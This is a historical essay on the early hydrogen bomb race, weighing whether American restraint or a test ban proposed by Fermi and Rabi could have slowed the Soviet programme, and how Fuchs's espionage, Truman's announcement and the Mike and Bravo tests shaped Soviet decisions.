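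In some respects 1952 was a better time than 1949 to make an offer. The United States now had something definite to hold back, and its threat to resume would have been credible because the test was already in preparation. The device, code-named Mike, weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon. The Soviet Union had not yet tested anything that used fusion. But Americans were fighting in Korea, and many scientists who had opposed the Super in 1949 had changed their minds once Teller and Ulam showed how to build it. Bethe had always said that he would work on the bomb if the Russians might get it first, and he now joined the project.

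The panel found no support in Washington. Acheson would not disturb a plan with so much technical and political momentum. He believed nobody could stop it, and Bundy thought he was almost surely right. No one asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. The only delay he considered was because of the presidential election, which fell a few days after the planned test. Galison and Bernstein say that he tried to move the test past election day but gave up when the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers said that even a brief delay would be too wasteful. In Bundy's account, by contrast, Truman regarded the suggestion as an attempt to let politics affect national security. In either case, the government would not delay the test by a few days, so it was unlikely to delay it by months to seek an agreement with Stalin. In 1954 Oppenheimer's accusers used his part in the panel's effort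 against him at the hearing that ended his government career.

### Bundy's test ban

Thirty years after the panel met, Bundy worked out what Fermi and Rabi's proposal might have looked like as a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have agreed to conduct no test explosion "involving thermonuclear reactions large enough to enter the international atmosphere". Neither would have needed access to the other's territory, and theoretical work, which had to come first in any case, could have continued in both countries.

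Bundy's ban would have been narrower than the original pledge, and better because it covered only what instruments could detect. Fermi and Rabi had wanted nations to give up "development or construction", most of which nobody outside a country could see. The ban would also have given Strauss and Teller some of what they wanted, since the United States could have stepped up its research while it waited for an answer.

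Bundy accepted that Truman had chosen correctly between the options his advisers gave him. But he objected that the choice between renouncing the weapon unilaterally and pursuing it as fast as possible was "too simple and sharp", and that nobody showed the President any other option. He thought a great opportunity to agree a test ban with Stalin may have been missed, and he wanted to know why nobody tried. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted promptly or that the ban would have lasted, and he was not sure that a world without thermonuclear warheads would have been better in every way.

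This claim is hard to refute because it is modest. Moscow would probably have refused, as it had refused the 1946 plan. But a refusal in 1950 would have done the Americans very little harm, because they had no workable design and did not conduct their first experiment with a thermonuclear explosion until May 1951.

Proposing a ban on the Super carried some risk. Compton feared that public discussion would alert the Soviets to the American project, and Bethe, who opposed the bomb, feared that a public controversy would push them into a race. A proposal would have shown Moscow that Washington took the weapon seriously, but Truman revealed the same thing in his announcement and asked for nothing in return.

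The historian Barton Bernstein returned to the 1952 episode in *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), asking in the subtitle whether it was a missed opportunity to stop the H-bomb. In their joint study, Galison and Bernstein describe Fermi and Rabi's plan as a middle way between the two camps, as Bundy does, but they put more emphasis on how little room there was for it. They call Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", given his inclinations, his worries about Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson. If so, a more polished proposal from Fermi and Rabi would probably have changed nothing in January 1950. This judgement concerns politics in Washington and leaves open whether the plan itself would have worked.

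### Secret research and the problem of the Layer Cake

A test ban would have permitted research, so a government could have finished its calculations, built a device and waited for a crisis before exploding it. The first test would have given ample warning if many were needed, as the committee thought they might be, but Mike worked at the first attempt. A violator with a sound design might therefore have revealed its breach and proved its weapon on the same day.

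Even so, York estimated that going from a proven prototype to a significant number of weapons typically takes several years, and the other side could have used those years too. He based his alternative histories of the race partly on this point. A ban might also have slowed the research it permitted. The Americans hit on the two-stage design while preparing the test of May 1951, code-named George, in which a large fission bomb ignited a small quantity of fusion fuel. The designers had arranged for radiation to carry energy from the fission bomb to the fuel, and Teller developed that mechanism into part of the new design. Bethe called the discovery largely accidental, and the choice of mechanism for George was one of the accidents he had in mind. Without a test to prepare for, the Americans might have taken much longer to find the two-stage design.

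The Layer Cake poses a harder problem. Suppose both governments had accepted a test ban in 1950 and Soviet scientists had still exploded this single-stage bomb in August 1953. York was confident that American analysts would have known at once that it was partly thermonuclear, but they would then have had to decide whether it broke the agreement. It probably would have under Bundy's wording, but arguably the booster that the General Advisory Committee had recommended would have too. Both used a comparatively large amount of fissile material to burn a smaller amount of fusion fuel. Soviet diplomats could have called the Layer Cake an improved fission bomb and cited American boosters as a precedent.

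Strauss came close to making this argument for the Soviets in 1953, when their government announced that it had exploded a hydrogen bomb. He was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and wanted to play the news down. His public statement said that the test had involved "both fission and thermonuclear reactions", and that American tests in 1951 and 1952 had included some "involving similar reactions". Under a test ban, Moscow could have defended its test in almost the same words.

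A president would have faced pressure to resume at once if he believed the Layer Cake was a breach, and would have looked gullible if he accepted the Soviet explanation. Under Fermi and Rabi's plan, any breach was supposed to be obvious, but people could have seen this explosion and still disputed whether it was one. Its size alone would not have settled this, because King, which used no fusion, had probably been more powerful.

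A ban on every test involving fusion would have been clearer, but the committee would have had to give up its booster. A ban on explosions above about a megaton would have allowed King, the boosters and the Layer Cake, and it would have ruled out Mike, Bravo and the Soviet test of November 1955, which were the kind of weapon the committee feared. But both sides could have gone on learning about fusion from smaller explosions, as the Americans did from George, and each would have been closer to a Super if the agreement broke down.

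## What moved the Soviet leadership, 1945 to 1955

American restraint could have slowed the Soviet Union only if Soviet leaders were reacting to what the Americans did. The physicist German Goncharov gave the most detailed account of their decisions in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* and its sequel, *The Race Accelerates*, both published in 1996. He concluded that they held off ordering a hydrogen bomb until Truman announced his own decision to pursue one on 31 January 1950.

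Goncharov had worked at the secret Soviet weapons laboratory at Sarov since the 1950s, helped design the two-stage bomb of 1955, and headed one of the laboratory's theoretical departments when he wrote. Most of his material came from the Russian Presidential Archive, which holds the papers of the highest Soviet policy-making bodies. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), which introduced Goncharov's work to American readers, David Holloway noted that foreign scholars could not use this archive.

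### Early reports and a small study

Soviet intelligence began reporting on American superbomb research in 1945, and in September it obtained a fairly concrete description of the original design. The physicist Yakov Frenkel knew nothing of these reports. That same month he suggested to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the fission project, that the heat of an atomic explosion could fuse light nuclei. Kurchatov already had information that the Americans were working on this idea.

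On 19 October 1945 The Times of London reported the physicist Marcus Oliphant's opinion that a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those dropped on Japan was now possible. Within a week the superbomb was on a list of questions that Beria wanted the physicist Yakov Terletskii to ask Niels Bohr. In Copenhagen in November, Bohr told Terletskii that he believed a superbomb made of some new substance was "unreal". According to Goncharov, Bohr's answer strengthened the view of the heads of the Soviet project that everything should go into the fission bomb, though it did not persuade them to dismiss the American reports.

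Two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put all work on uranium under a nine-member Special Committee. Beria chaired it, and the other members included Kurchatov and the rising party leader Georgy Malenkov. Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at the Sarov laboratory, explains that the Special Committee's own decisions had no legal force. It drafted decrees for the Council of Ministers, which Stalin approved as the Council's chairman.

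In December 1945 the theorist Yakov Zel'dovich read the Special Committee's technical council a report he had written with three colleagues on getting energy from light elements. The council asked for measurements of how readily light nuclei react with one another, but it did not order theoretical work or set up a programme. Zel'dovich and a few others began calculations in Moscow in June 1946. The American effort was similarly modest. News from America had made Soviet officials curious about the superbomb, but they were not yet willing to spend much on it.

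### Fuchs's papers and the decrees of June 1948

In September 1947 Klaus Fuchs met the Soviet intelligence officer Aleksandr Feklisov in London. Feklisov had ten questions, the first about the superbomb. Fuchs said that Fermi and Teller had in effect proved by early 1946 that it would work, but that he did not know whether anyone had started to build it. On 13 March 1948 Fuchs handed over documents describing the design in detail.

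The Ministry of State Security sent a translation to Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, on 20 April. Three days later Beria told Kurchatov, Yulii Khariton (the head of design at Sarov) and the administrator Boris Vannikov to analyse the papers and propose a response. They reported on 5 May, and the Council of Ministers adopted two decrees on 10 June, just over seven weeks after the papers reached Stalin.

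In the first decree, the Council of Ministers told the Sarov laboratory to check by theory and experiment whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, with a target date of 1 June 1949. In the second, it gave the Physics Institute in Moscow 48 hours to create a theoretical group under Igor Tamm. The Council also ordered a separate room for Sakharov, a junior member of the group, to live in. But it had not yet decided to build a hydrogen bomb. Goncharov stresses that the stated aim was the "testing of existing data" on whether one was possible.

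The decrees followed American documents rather than any new American decision. Fuchs's papers described a two-year-old design that nobody had managed to make work, but Soviet leaders read them as direct evidence that the Americans might be making major advances. The American effort they were reacting to was mostly imagined. The United States had been doing very little for two years, but Soviet leaders could not see that. This quiet inactivity differs from the public renunciation that the General Advisory Committee wanted, but it shows that a low level of American work was not enough to keep the Soviet Union from expanding its own.

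### A recommendation without a decision

The Tamm group's main product was Sakharov's Layer Cake. Sergei Vavilov, the director of the Physics Institute, reported the idea to Beria on 11 April 1949, and Khariton recommended it to Vannikov as "extremely ingenious". The leading people met at Sarov from 4 to 9 June, with Sakharov attending on Beria's orders. They adopted a research plan for 1949 and 1950 that covered both the Layer Cake and the Tube, the Soviet version of the original American design, and recommended how to organise the work after that. Beria made no new administrative decision on these recommendations for nearly eight months.

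Holloway and Chernyshev differ somewhat on how much there was to decide. Holloway said in his Atomic Heritage Foundation interview that the physicists thought a hydrogen bomb was probably possible but would take a lot of work, and that they recommended Beria go ahead. Chernyshev quotes a less encouraging report that Vannikov and Kurchatov sent Beria after visiting Sarov that month. They wrote that the theorists had not fully established whether the energy of light nuclei was usable, and had not yet supplied the data needed to begin even a preliminary design. If that was the advice Beria received, he had good reason to let the theorists continue for a while before paying for factories.

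Beria also had a fission bomb to deliver, and Holloway thinks he set the recommendation aside because the first fission test preoccupied him. This is very plausible, since a hydrogen bomb needed a fission bomb to ignite it and the fission project was late. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the first test came twenty months after the government's target date.

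But the test succeeded on 29 August 1949, and Beria still did nothing about the hydrogen bomb for five months. This delay fits the view that he was waiting for the Americans, but a shortage of plutonium could also explain it. Holloway reports from the Special Committee's minutes that the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a second fission bomb only on 1 November and for a third only on 28 December. Chernyshev puts the Soviet stock at the end of the year at 19 kilograms, while American reactors had produced about 950. Fission bombs therefore still had priority for resources after the August test.

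Research continued in the meantime. A special group at Sarov had been working on the hydrogen bomb since February 1949, and on 2 December the head of the laboratory, Pavel Zernov, ordered that more theorists be recruited for it. Zernov could not commit the government to building a bomb, but the effort was growing two months before Truman's public announcement.

### The decree of February 1950

Within four days of Truman's announcement, according to Goncharov, the Special Committee discussed how to ensure progress on the hydrogen bomb. In a study of how other nuclear powers reacted to the American programme, four historians at Moscow State University date the meeting to 4 February (Belousov, Bueverov and colleagues, 2024, *Реакция ядерных держав на разработку и испытания термоядерного оружия США*). Beria used the meeting to commission a plan of specific steps.

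About three weeks later, Beria sent Stalin the draft decrees with a covering letter. According to Belousov and colleagues, he wrote that American statements about a bomb more powerful than the atomic bomb were not far from the truth, and that having such a weapon would serve Soviet security. Holloway summarised the letter more bluntly in his Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, saying Beria told Stalin that the enemy seemed likely to get a powerful new weapon, and that a Soviet one would be difficult and expensive but necessary because the Americans would have theirs. Stalin signed the decrees straight away.

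This letter is better evidence than the dates, because in it Beria cites American plans as a reason for Stalin to act. Officials who want money often point to the enemy, and Beria may have wanted the project anyway. But he had not asked for it in June, when he had the physicists' recommendation, or in the autumn, after a successful test. Truman had at least given him a better argument for it.

The Council of Ministers adopted the main decree on 26 February 1950. It made the Layer Cake the first priority and specified a yield of one megaton and a weight of no more than five tons. Work on the Tube was to continue. Khariton took charge, with Tamm and Zel'dovich as his deputies. They had to complete a model of the Layer Cake by 1 May 1952, test it in June and submit proposals for the full-scale bomb in October. The Council wanted the full-scale bomb finished in 1954.

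In 1948 the Council had asked whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Now it specified a particular bomb, its weight and a date, and began to pay for the industry to build it. A second decree that day organised the production of tritium. Decrees later in 1950 provided for a special reactor to make more tritium and for a supply of fuel containing lithium-6, a light form of lithium.

Beria also became less strict about secrecy. In 1949 he had kept the intelligence even from Tamm, but at the end of March 1950 he ordered that Tamm be shown Fuchs's papers of 1948. By then Sakharov had moved to Sarov, and Tamm followed in April. These changes might have happened in any project moving from study to construction, but a shortage of plutonium does not easily explain them.

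### Beria's memo and the test of August 1953

By 1951 it was clear that the model would not be ready to test in 1952, and on 29 December the Council of Ministers moved the test to March 1953. Chernyshev says the decree also required the country's leading theorists and mathematicians, including Lev Landau and Andrei Kolmogorov, to concentrate on the project. The United States had carried out its George test that May, but neither Chernyshev nor Goncharov connects the decree with it. The test seems to have been delayed because the Layer Cake was harder to build than its sponsors had hoped.

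The United States exploded Mike on 1 November 1952. On 2 December Beria sent a memo to Kurchatov and the directorate that ran the nuclear industry. He wrote that solving the problem of the Layer Cake was "of paramount importance" and that, judging from certain data, the Americans had tested devices of this type. Kurchatov was to go to Sarov with the administrator Avraami Zavenyagin and tell Sakharov, Tamm and six others to "marshal every effort" to finish successfully.

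Beria mentions the American tests himself, which is direct evidence of American influence in this case. But he knew very little about them. Mike was a two-stage device, a different type from the Layer Cake, and Belousov and colleagues found that Soviet officials were still unsure what it was more than half a year later. In late June 1953 Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister then in charge of the nuclear industry, reported to Malenkov, who had become premier when Stalin died in March. Malyshev said only that the Americans had, with some probability, exploded a model of a hydrogen bomb. Estimates of its power ranged from 150 kilotons to several megatons. In August the leadership asked TASS, the Soviet news agency, to find out whether American officials had ever announced a hydrogen bomb, and TASS found no direct statement.

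The memo also probably didn't make the bomb come much sooner. The test planned for March 1953 took place on 12 August, five months behind the revised schedule and fourteen months behind the original one. It might have been later still without Beria's pressure, but he could not make the scientists and factories deliver more than they were able to. According to Chernyshev, mathematicians did not work out how to calculate the shock waves in the bomb's layers until 1952. Soviet scientists separated their first three grams of lithium-6 in June 1950, and industrial production had begun by January 1953.

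The bomb released about 400 kilotons. It was the model the 1950 decree had called for, and an aircraft could drop it, but it was not yet the one-megaton weapon (Wellerstein and Geist 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*).

The next major decision owed more to Soviet success than to any American event. After the test, Sakharov rashly announced that he could make a much more powerful single-stage bomb, and on 20 November 1953 the Council of Ministers ordered its development. The idea turned out badly and distracted the theorists. In the weeks after the American Bravo test of March 1954, the designers found the two-stage design. The Council put off the single-stage test in July 1955, and it never took place. The designers successfully tested the two-stage bomb that November.

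### Whether American choices set the Soviet pace

Goncharov's conclusion has a good deal of support. Holloway wrote in 1996 that Fuchs's information, Truman's decision, and the Mike and Bravo tests "all increased the urgency of the Soviet effort". Chernyshev also links the February 1950 decree to Truman's decision.

The timing in 1950 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If Beria was certain to take up the June recommendations within two years, and equally likely to do so on any day, the chance that he would do so in the four days after Truman's announcement was about one in 180. This calculation is crude because the Special Committee had other reasons to meet and some months were more likely than others. Still, the timing and Beria's letter together are strong evidence that the announcement prompted the meeting.

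Dates alone can mislead, though. On 30 January 1950 Stalin let the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, know that he was now willing to help him attack the South. Had the message gone out two days later, it could have been mistaken for a response to Truman. Holloway traces Stalin's willingness mainly to the communist victory in China, which is the reason Stalin himself gave Kim. The British also arrested Fuchs on 2 February, in the week of the Special Committee's meeting, after he had confessed at the end of January. Moscow had lost a valuable source on American weapons, and this may have added to the alarm.

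Beria either missed the leaks on American television and in newspaper columns before the announcement or did not think they called for a decision. The President's official statement moved him to act. This seems to favour the General Advisory Committee's position, since it suggests that Washington's public commitments could make a difference in Moscow, at least when the commitment was to build. It does not follow that a public commitment not to build would have had the opposite effect, because Soviet leaders had much less reason to believe it than to believe a commitment to build.

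Holloway himself once put less weight on Truman's decision. In his *Research note* of 1979, written long before the archives opened, he observed that Soviet writers did not cite it as a stimulus. He thought that Soviet decisions responded to internal pressures as well as American actions. But the silence of Soviet writers means little, because the government would not tell even its own officers about the weapon and was not going to let anyone publish its reasons for building one. Belousov and colleagues found that Soviet newspapers presented the American project as more atomic blackmail, and hardly used the words "hydrogen bomb" until August 1953.

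The point about internal pressures has held up better. Vavilov and Khariton promoted the Layer Cake through the spring of 1949 because they thought it was a good idea. Some designers at Sarov were looking for a way to build a two-stage bomb in 1952, before the Mike test. The decree of November 1953 followed from Sakharov's enthusiasm for his own proposal.

An episode in July 1950 shows how the two kinds of motive could mix. The laboratory's scientific council considered a fission bomb of several hundred kilotons, which Goncharov says its members regarded as fully competitive with the Layer Cake. They decided that it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, partly because only a hydrogen bomb would show that they had harnessed the energy of light elements, and because that energy was potentially unlimited. The fission bomb would have been enough if they had wanted only a very large explosion in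 a few years' time. The Soviet Union finished developing it in 1953 and never tested it. In his 2018 interview, Holloway described the "mimetic quality" of the competition, especially on the Soviet side, where the leadership felt it had to have whatever the Americans had. The council's reasoning fits that description, but its physicists also seem to have wanted to solve the more interesting problem.

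### What the published documents can settle

Outsiders can now check much of what Goncharov reported. President Boris Yeltsin set up a commission on declassification in the 1990s, and between 1998 and 2010 the Russian nuclear ministry and its successor published *The USSR Atomic Project*, a collection of documents in three volumes and twelve books. It includes the record of the February 1950 meeting, Beria's letter to Stalin and Malyshev's cautious report.

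The collection is not independent of Goncharov, who was the chief compiler of the two books on the hydrogen bomb. In 1996 he had thanked the general editor, Lev Ryabev, then first deputy minister of atomic energy, for making his articles possible. A reader can therefore confirm that the documents exist and contain what Goncharov reported, but can't easily find out what he or the ministry left out. The most useful missing evidence would concern the autumn of 1949. Goncharov gives no reason for Beria's delay, and Holloway's explanation, that Beria was busy, is sensible but isn't based on anything Beria is known to have said.

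Goncharov's background also gives reason to trust some of his claims more than others. Holloway describes a bitter Russian dispute in the 1990s over whether scientists or spies deserved the credit for Soviet nuclear weapons. Goncharov was on the scientists' side, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the spies' role when he wrote that intelligence reports on American work had started Soviet research on the hydrogen bomb, though two retired intelligence officers, one of them Feklisov, helped him. The claim that Soviet leaders waited for Truman is more convenient for a Russian weapons designer, because it makes the United States responsible for the race. Chernyshev, who makes the same connection, calls the Soviet hydrogen bomb a "decisive step toward peace". But Beria's letter supports them both, and he wrote it for Stalin in 1950 without considering how historians would divide the blame.

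Truman's announcement very probably caused the Soviet government to order a hydrogen bomb in February 1950 rather than later. The documents do not show how much later the order would otherwise have come. Belousov and colleagues compare the Soviet leaders to runners crouched at the start, with Truman's directive as the starting shot. The comparison is apt, but the leaders might have gone ahead even without the directive. The research plan adopted at Sarov in June 1949 ran only to the end of 1950, so Beria would have had to decide what came next within about a year of Truman's announcement. He might then have ordered a bomb or another two years of research.

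## What Soviet designers learned from American work

The decree of February 1950 committed the Soviet Union to building a hydrogen bomb, but nobody in the country yet knew how to make one of unlimited power. Soviet designers found the two-stage design only in 1954. American work could have helped them through spies, the radioactive debris of tests, or the news that a test had succeeded.

### What Fuchs's papers were worth

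Klaus Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946, so he knew only the hydrogen bomb design that Teller's group had at the time. In May 1952 Hans Bethe wrote a secret history of the American programme, partly to correct what he thought was a widespread belief that the Russians could have developed a usable weapon directly from what Fuchs told them. He argued that a Soviet team that started from the original design must have failed, as the Americans had. He told Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that if the Russians had followed Fuchs, "we can only be happy", because they would have wasted a great deal of effort.

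Bethe considered the American discovery largely accidental, so he also thought the Russians were unlikely to have got from the failed design to the successful one by themselves. In the passages that Hirsch and Mathews published, he says that the calculations alone would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course.

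Teller worried more specifically that Fuchs might have passed on an idea he had heard at the 1946 conference, which later became central to the two-stage design. If so, Soviet scientists might have seen its use before Teller and Ulam did.

Fuchs had passed the idea on, although he told the FBI that he had not. But according to Holloway, Soviet scientists in the late 1940s did not understand what it could do in a two-stage bomb, and neither did Teller or Ulam until about March 1951. Fuchs's papers of 1948 presented it as a way to ignite the original American design, the Tube. From a progress report that Khariton drafted in December 1950, Goncharov learned that Khariton's team preferred a simpler way to ignite the Tube and kept Fuchs's arrangement as a backup without analysing it. American scientists, by contrast, had been studying a similar arrangement more intensively since October 1949,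 and used it in the George device, which they were preparing when they found the two-stage design.

Soviet theorists meanwhile kept working on the Tube. Groups at five institutes contributed calculations, and the Sarov laboratory did not decide to abandon it until December 1953, seven and a half years after Soviet calculations began. The ministry in charge confirmed the decision early in 1954. Holloway concludes that Bethe was right and that Fuchs's information did not provide the basis for a workable design. The Russians would have gained more from learning that the Americans had given up on the Tube in 1950, but Fuchs was under arrest by then. Goncharov attributes the Soviet decision entirely to Soviet calculations.

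The papers still helped the Soviet programme. They alarmed its leaders into hiring Tamm's group to check the design, and the group came up with the Layer Cake instead. Goncharov also cites the intelligence reports as one reason the two countries had roughly equal stocks of ideas by 1950.

Some Russian authors give Fuchs more credit and believe that he supplied the essential idea of the Soviet two-stage bomb. Chernyshev disagrees, arguing that the 1948 scheme used the idea differently from the 1955 bomb. Since his article celebrates the Soviet project as a national achievement, he would naturally prefer a Soviet discovery. But one of the opponents he cites is Vladimir Ritus, who worked under Sakharov on both the Layer Cake and the two-stage bomb and had no obvious reason to belittle his own team. Tamm had seen Fuchs's papers in 1950, so somebody may have remembered them in 1954, but neither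 Chernyshev nor Goncharov cites a document showing that anyone did. If the answer was in those papers, Soviet scientists had it for six years without recognising it, so something else has to explain why they recognised it in 1954.

### Whether fallout gave the idea away

In 1990, Hirsch and Mathews accepted Bethe's view of Fuchs and asked how the Soviet Union could then have caught up so fast. They suggested that the Americans had revealed the secret themselves through the fallout from the Mike test of 1952.

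A two-stage bomb compresses its fusion fuel far more than ordinary explosives could, and the heaviest elements in its debris show signs of this compression. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the compression was the "key to the whole business" and that Sakharov could "very easily" have inferred it. When they asked whether the Russians would have needed about three years to absorb this lesson and build a bomb, he said that was exactly what he thought, but that he couldn't prove it.

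American experience made the theory plausible. Vannevar Bush, who had led the panel that reviewed debris from the first Soviet fission test, testified in 1954 that the debris had revealed the type of bomb and a good deal about how the Russians had made it. In 1953 a committee under Bethe worked out from fallout that the Layer Cake was not a true hydrogen bomb. Even Teller later wrote that atmospheric tests had yielded a great deal of information about Soviet progress, and he regretted not using this as an argument against the 1963 test ban treaty.

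Hirsch and Mathews also had a precedent. Bethe said that British scientists had told him in 1960 that they found the secret of compression by analysing debris from the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had collected and given to them. This would be good evidence that a capable team can get the main idea from fallout, though it rests on Bethe's memory in 1989 of a conversation almost thirty years earlier. Getting the idea this way also depends on the quality of the samples. Bethe contrasted the British with the French, who in the early days collected debris on the ground, received none from the Americans and took much longer to get a hydrogen bomb. So the British case is relevant to the Soviet one only if Soviet scientists had good samples of the debris from Mike. Hirsch and Mathews admitted that they did not know whether the Russians had used the debris at all.

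A Soviet physics journal, *Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk*, translated their article in May 1991 in the hope that the country's own weapons designers would respond. The reply came five years later, once the authorities had lifted some of the restrictions on what the designers could publish. In *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*, Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) denied that fallout from Mike had given Soviet designers the idea. Holloway thought that Goncharov's research supported this denial, and that the designers had learned nothing of interest from the test.

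Khariton was hardly a neutral witness. He had directed the work and had already taken the scientists' side in their dispute with former intelligence officers. In *The Khariton version*, he and Smirnov rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the first Soviet fission bomb, and suggested that some members of the secret services had exaggerated their part. The officers had the opposite interest, because their service looked more important if the physicists had depended on it. Holloway thought national pride was also at stake, because Russians were arguing over whether their scientists had made a real contribution or the country was condemned to catch up by stealing or borrowing from the West. For someone on the scientists' side, an idea taken from American fallout would have been almost as embarrassing as one taken from Fuchs.

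The fallout theory also suited some Americans. Bethe had quarrelled with Teller over the hydrogen bomb for decades. If the Soviets had learned the secret from Mike's fallout, those who had insisted on testing early had given it away, and Hirsch and Mathews named Teller among them.

A top-secret Soviet report approved in February 1955 is more useful than any of these recollections. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes the debris Soviet scientists had collected from American tests. They did not collect any from Mike over the Soviet Union until March 1953, about four months after the explosion, and then they got very little. Their first systematic study took place between March and June 1954, during the next series of American tests. Aircraft covered some 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China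 but brought back much less material than the scientists had expected.

Even with these samples, Kurchatov and his colleagues did not recognise what the Americans had built. They concluded that the three explosions they had studied most closely, including Bravo, were thermonuclear and similar to the Layer Cake, but all three were two-stage bombs. The chemists may not have known about the work at Sarov, but Kurchatov certainly did, because he had chaired a meeting there on the two-stage design in December 1954. If fallout had revealed that design to Soviet scientists, it is hard to see why he would have approved a report that likened the American bombs to an older Soviet one. The debris of Mike almost certainly did not give the Russians the idea, though it could perhaps have given it to someone with American samples and methods.

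### What the test of March 1954 proved

Goncharov did not think Soviet designers had copied the American design, but he thought an American test had helped them find their own. He wrote that the Bravo test of 1 March 1954 finally made clear that an effective way to build a very powerful hydrogen bomb existed and that the Americans had found it. The American design could not be a version of the Tube, which Soviet theorists had just shown to be impossible, or a single-stage bomb like the Layer Cake, which could not be made powerful enough. "The only thing left was a two-stage scheme." By his account, the designers found the missing idea in March and April.

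If so, the Russians learned from Bravo that the problem had a solution. They could also tell roughly where to look, but only because they had already eliminated the other candidates, having failed with the Tube and seen the limits of the Layer Cake. Mike had been much less helpful, since Beria took it for something like the Layer Cake.

But Soviet designers had been thinking about two-stage bombs since at least January 1949, when Sakharov suggested using an extra fission bomb to compress the Layer Cake, though nobody knew how to do it. In 1952 the physicist Viktor Davidenko began pressing the theorists to take up a two-stage design, and Goncharov says the search started before Mike. The 1953 work plan included a feasibility study. That year the administrator Avraami Zavenyagin and the theorist David Frank-Kamenetskii also proposed schemes of their own.

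Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich sent Khariton a preliminary plan for a two-stage bomb on 14 January 1954, more than six weeks before Bravo. They had most of the concept but had not yet found the best way to carry energy from the fission bomb to the second stage. Goncharov writes that the theorists seriously doubted their scheme would work, and that the difficulties they expected left them without "any optimism or enthusiasm". Bravo gave them a reason to believe that the two-stage approach they already had on paper could succeed.

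Goncharov's account deserves some trust because it gives the Americans part of the credit, which a Soviet weapons designer had no obvious wish to do. That concession was fairly easy to make, though, since he still credits his colleagues with the discovery itself. He also helped develop the bomb, so he was well placed to know what his colleagues were thinking. But he was writing 42 years later, and the documents from the spring of 1954 do not fit his neat elimination of the alternatives especially well.

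Chernyshev describes two of these documents. On 26 March, more than three weeks after Bravo, the Council of Ministers confirmed that the laboratory's most important task was Sakharov's improved single-stage bomb, with a yield of two megatons, and asked for a test of a weaker version by the end of the year. The next day Khariton's technical council rejected one variant of this bomb and decided to concentrate on another. Chernyshev infers that nobody had yet found the two-stage idea, and he puts the discovery in late spring or early summer. If Bravo had convinced the designers that a two-stage bomb was the only option left, it is odd that they were still concentrating on a single-stage one almost four weeks later. They may have felt bound by the government's order, or they may have reached that conclusion more slowly than Goncharov remembered.

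Goncharov knew of only one document from those months that bears on who had the idea, a report that Sakharov and his colleague Yuri Romanov signed on 6 August. The passage he quotes credits a "team effort" and does not mention American tests. So his claim about Bravo rests mainly on the timing and participants' memories.

The designers also probably knew before Bravo that the Americans could make enormous explosions. When Kurchatov's laboratory planned its collection flights in 1954, it relied on calculations by Davidenko, who had been urging his colleagues towards a two-stage bomb. He had taken Mike's yield to be 17 megatons, which was too high, but even the true yield was far beyond that of a Layer Cake. Chernyshev reports that in late 1953 and early 1954 the laboratory had orders to "catch up with the USA" by developing a bomb of 10 to 15 megatons, while its theorists calculated that a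 Layer Cake of the existing size could not reach even two. If Chernyshev has the dates right, Mike had already provided much of the evidence that such a bomb was possible, and Bravo removed the remaining doubt.

### How much of the Soviet pace rested on American success

Chernyshev compares how long each country took to get from the two-stage idea to a test. The Americans took about twenty months, from March 1951 to November 1952. The Russians tested in November 1955, so they took about as long if they found the idea in March 1954, and slightly less if they found it on Chernyshev's later date. So the Soviet Union tested three years later because it found the idea three years later, and anything that brought the idea forward by a year probably brought the bomb forward by about a year.

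The Russians could build the bomb so quickly because of their own earlier work. The Layer Cake had given them a supply of fusion fuel, tested methods of calculation and a working model for the second stage. Goncharov says that when they found the two-stage idea, they had everything they needed to use it. The United States, which started building its plant only in May 1952, had been slower to produce the same fuel in quantity. American success helped this part of the Soviet effort only indirectly, by making Soviet leaders more willing to pay for it.

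It is harder to say how long the designers would have taken to find the idea without the encouragement of the Bravo test. Their own calculations had led them to give up the Tube, and they were discovering the limits of the single-stage bomb for themselves. Their plan of January 1954 was close to the answer. Ulam had brought Teller a comparable proposal early in 1951, and Teller suggested the better way of transferring the energy when they discussed it. On this evidence, the Soviet designers might have needed only a few more months.

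But good scientists can overlook a step for years. The Americans had the relevant idea in 1946 and did not see its importance until 1951. Sakharov suggested compressing the Layer Cake with a fission bomb in 1949, then did little with the idea for five years. In early 1954 the theorists doubted that their scheme would work, and the government had ordered them to build something else. If the theorists had not known that the Americans had succeeded, they could reasonably have put the scheme aside and spent another year or two trying to improve the Layer Cake.

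Bravo alone probably saved the Soviet programme several months, and possibly a year or more. All the American tests together probably saved it more, because without Mike the laboratory would have had no 10-megaton American explosion to match. York argued that the Soviet bomb would have come much later without Mike, relying partly on what Soviet scientists could learn from the fallout. They seem to have learned almost nothing about the design from it, so his argument now depends on the encouragement and pressure that the tests provided.

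As far as anyone has shown, the United States kept the two-stage design secret from the Soviet Union. But it could not have hidden a 15-megaton explosion in the Pacific, and Soviet designers found the size of that explosion the most useful information. The United States could have kept it from them only by not testing.

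## What would probably have happened if the United States had held back

Without American tests, Soviet designers would not have known that anyone had succeeded with a two-stage design, and they would probably have taken longer to find it. But the Americans would have stopped looking for it too, so even with a Soviet delay, it is unclear who would have been first. In 1975 Herbert York tried to answer that question with dates. He did not have the Soviet documents, and some of his assumptions now look wrong.

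### Rules for a history that did not happen

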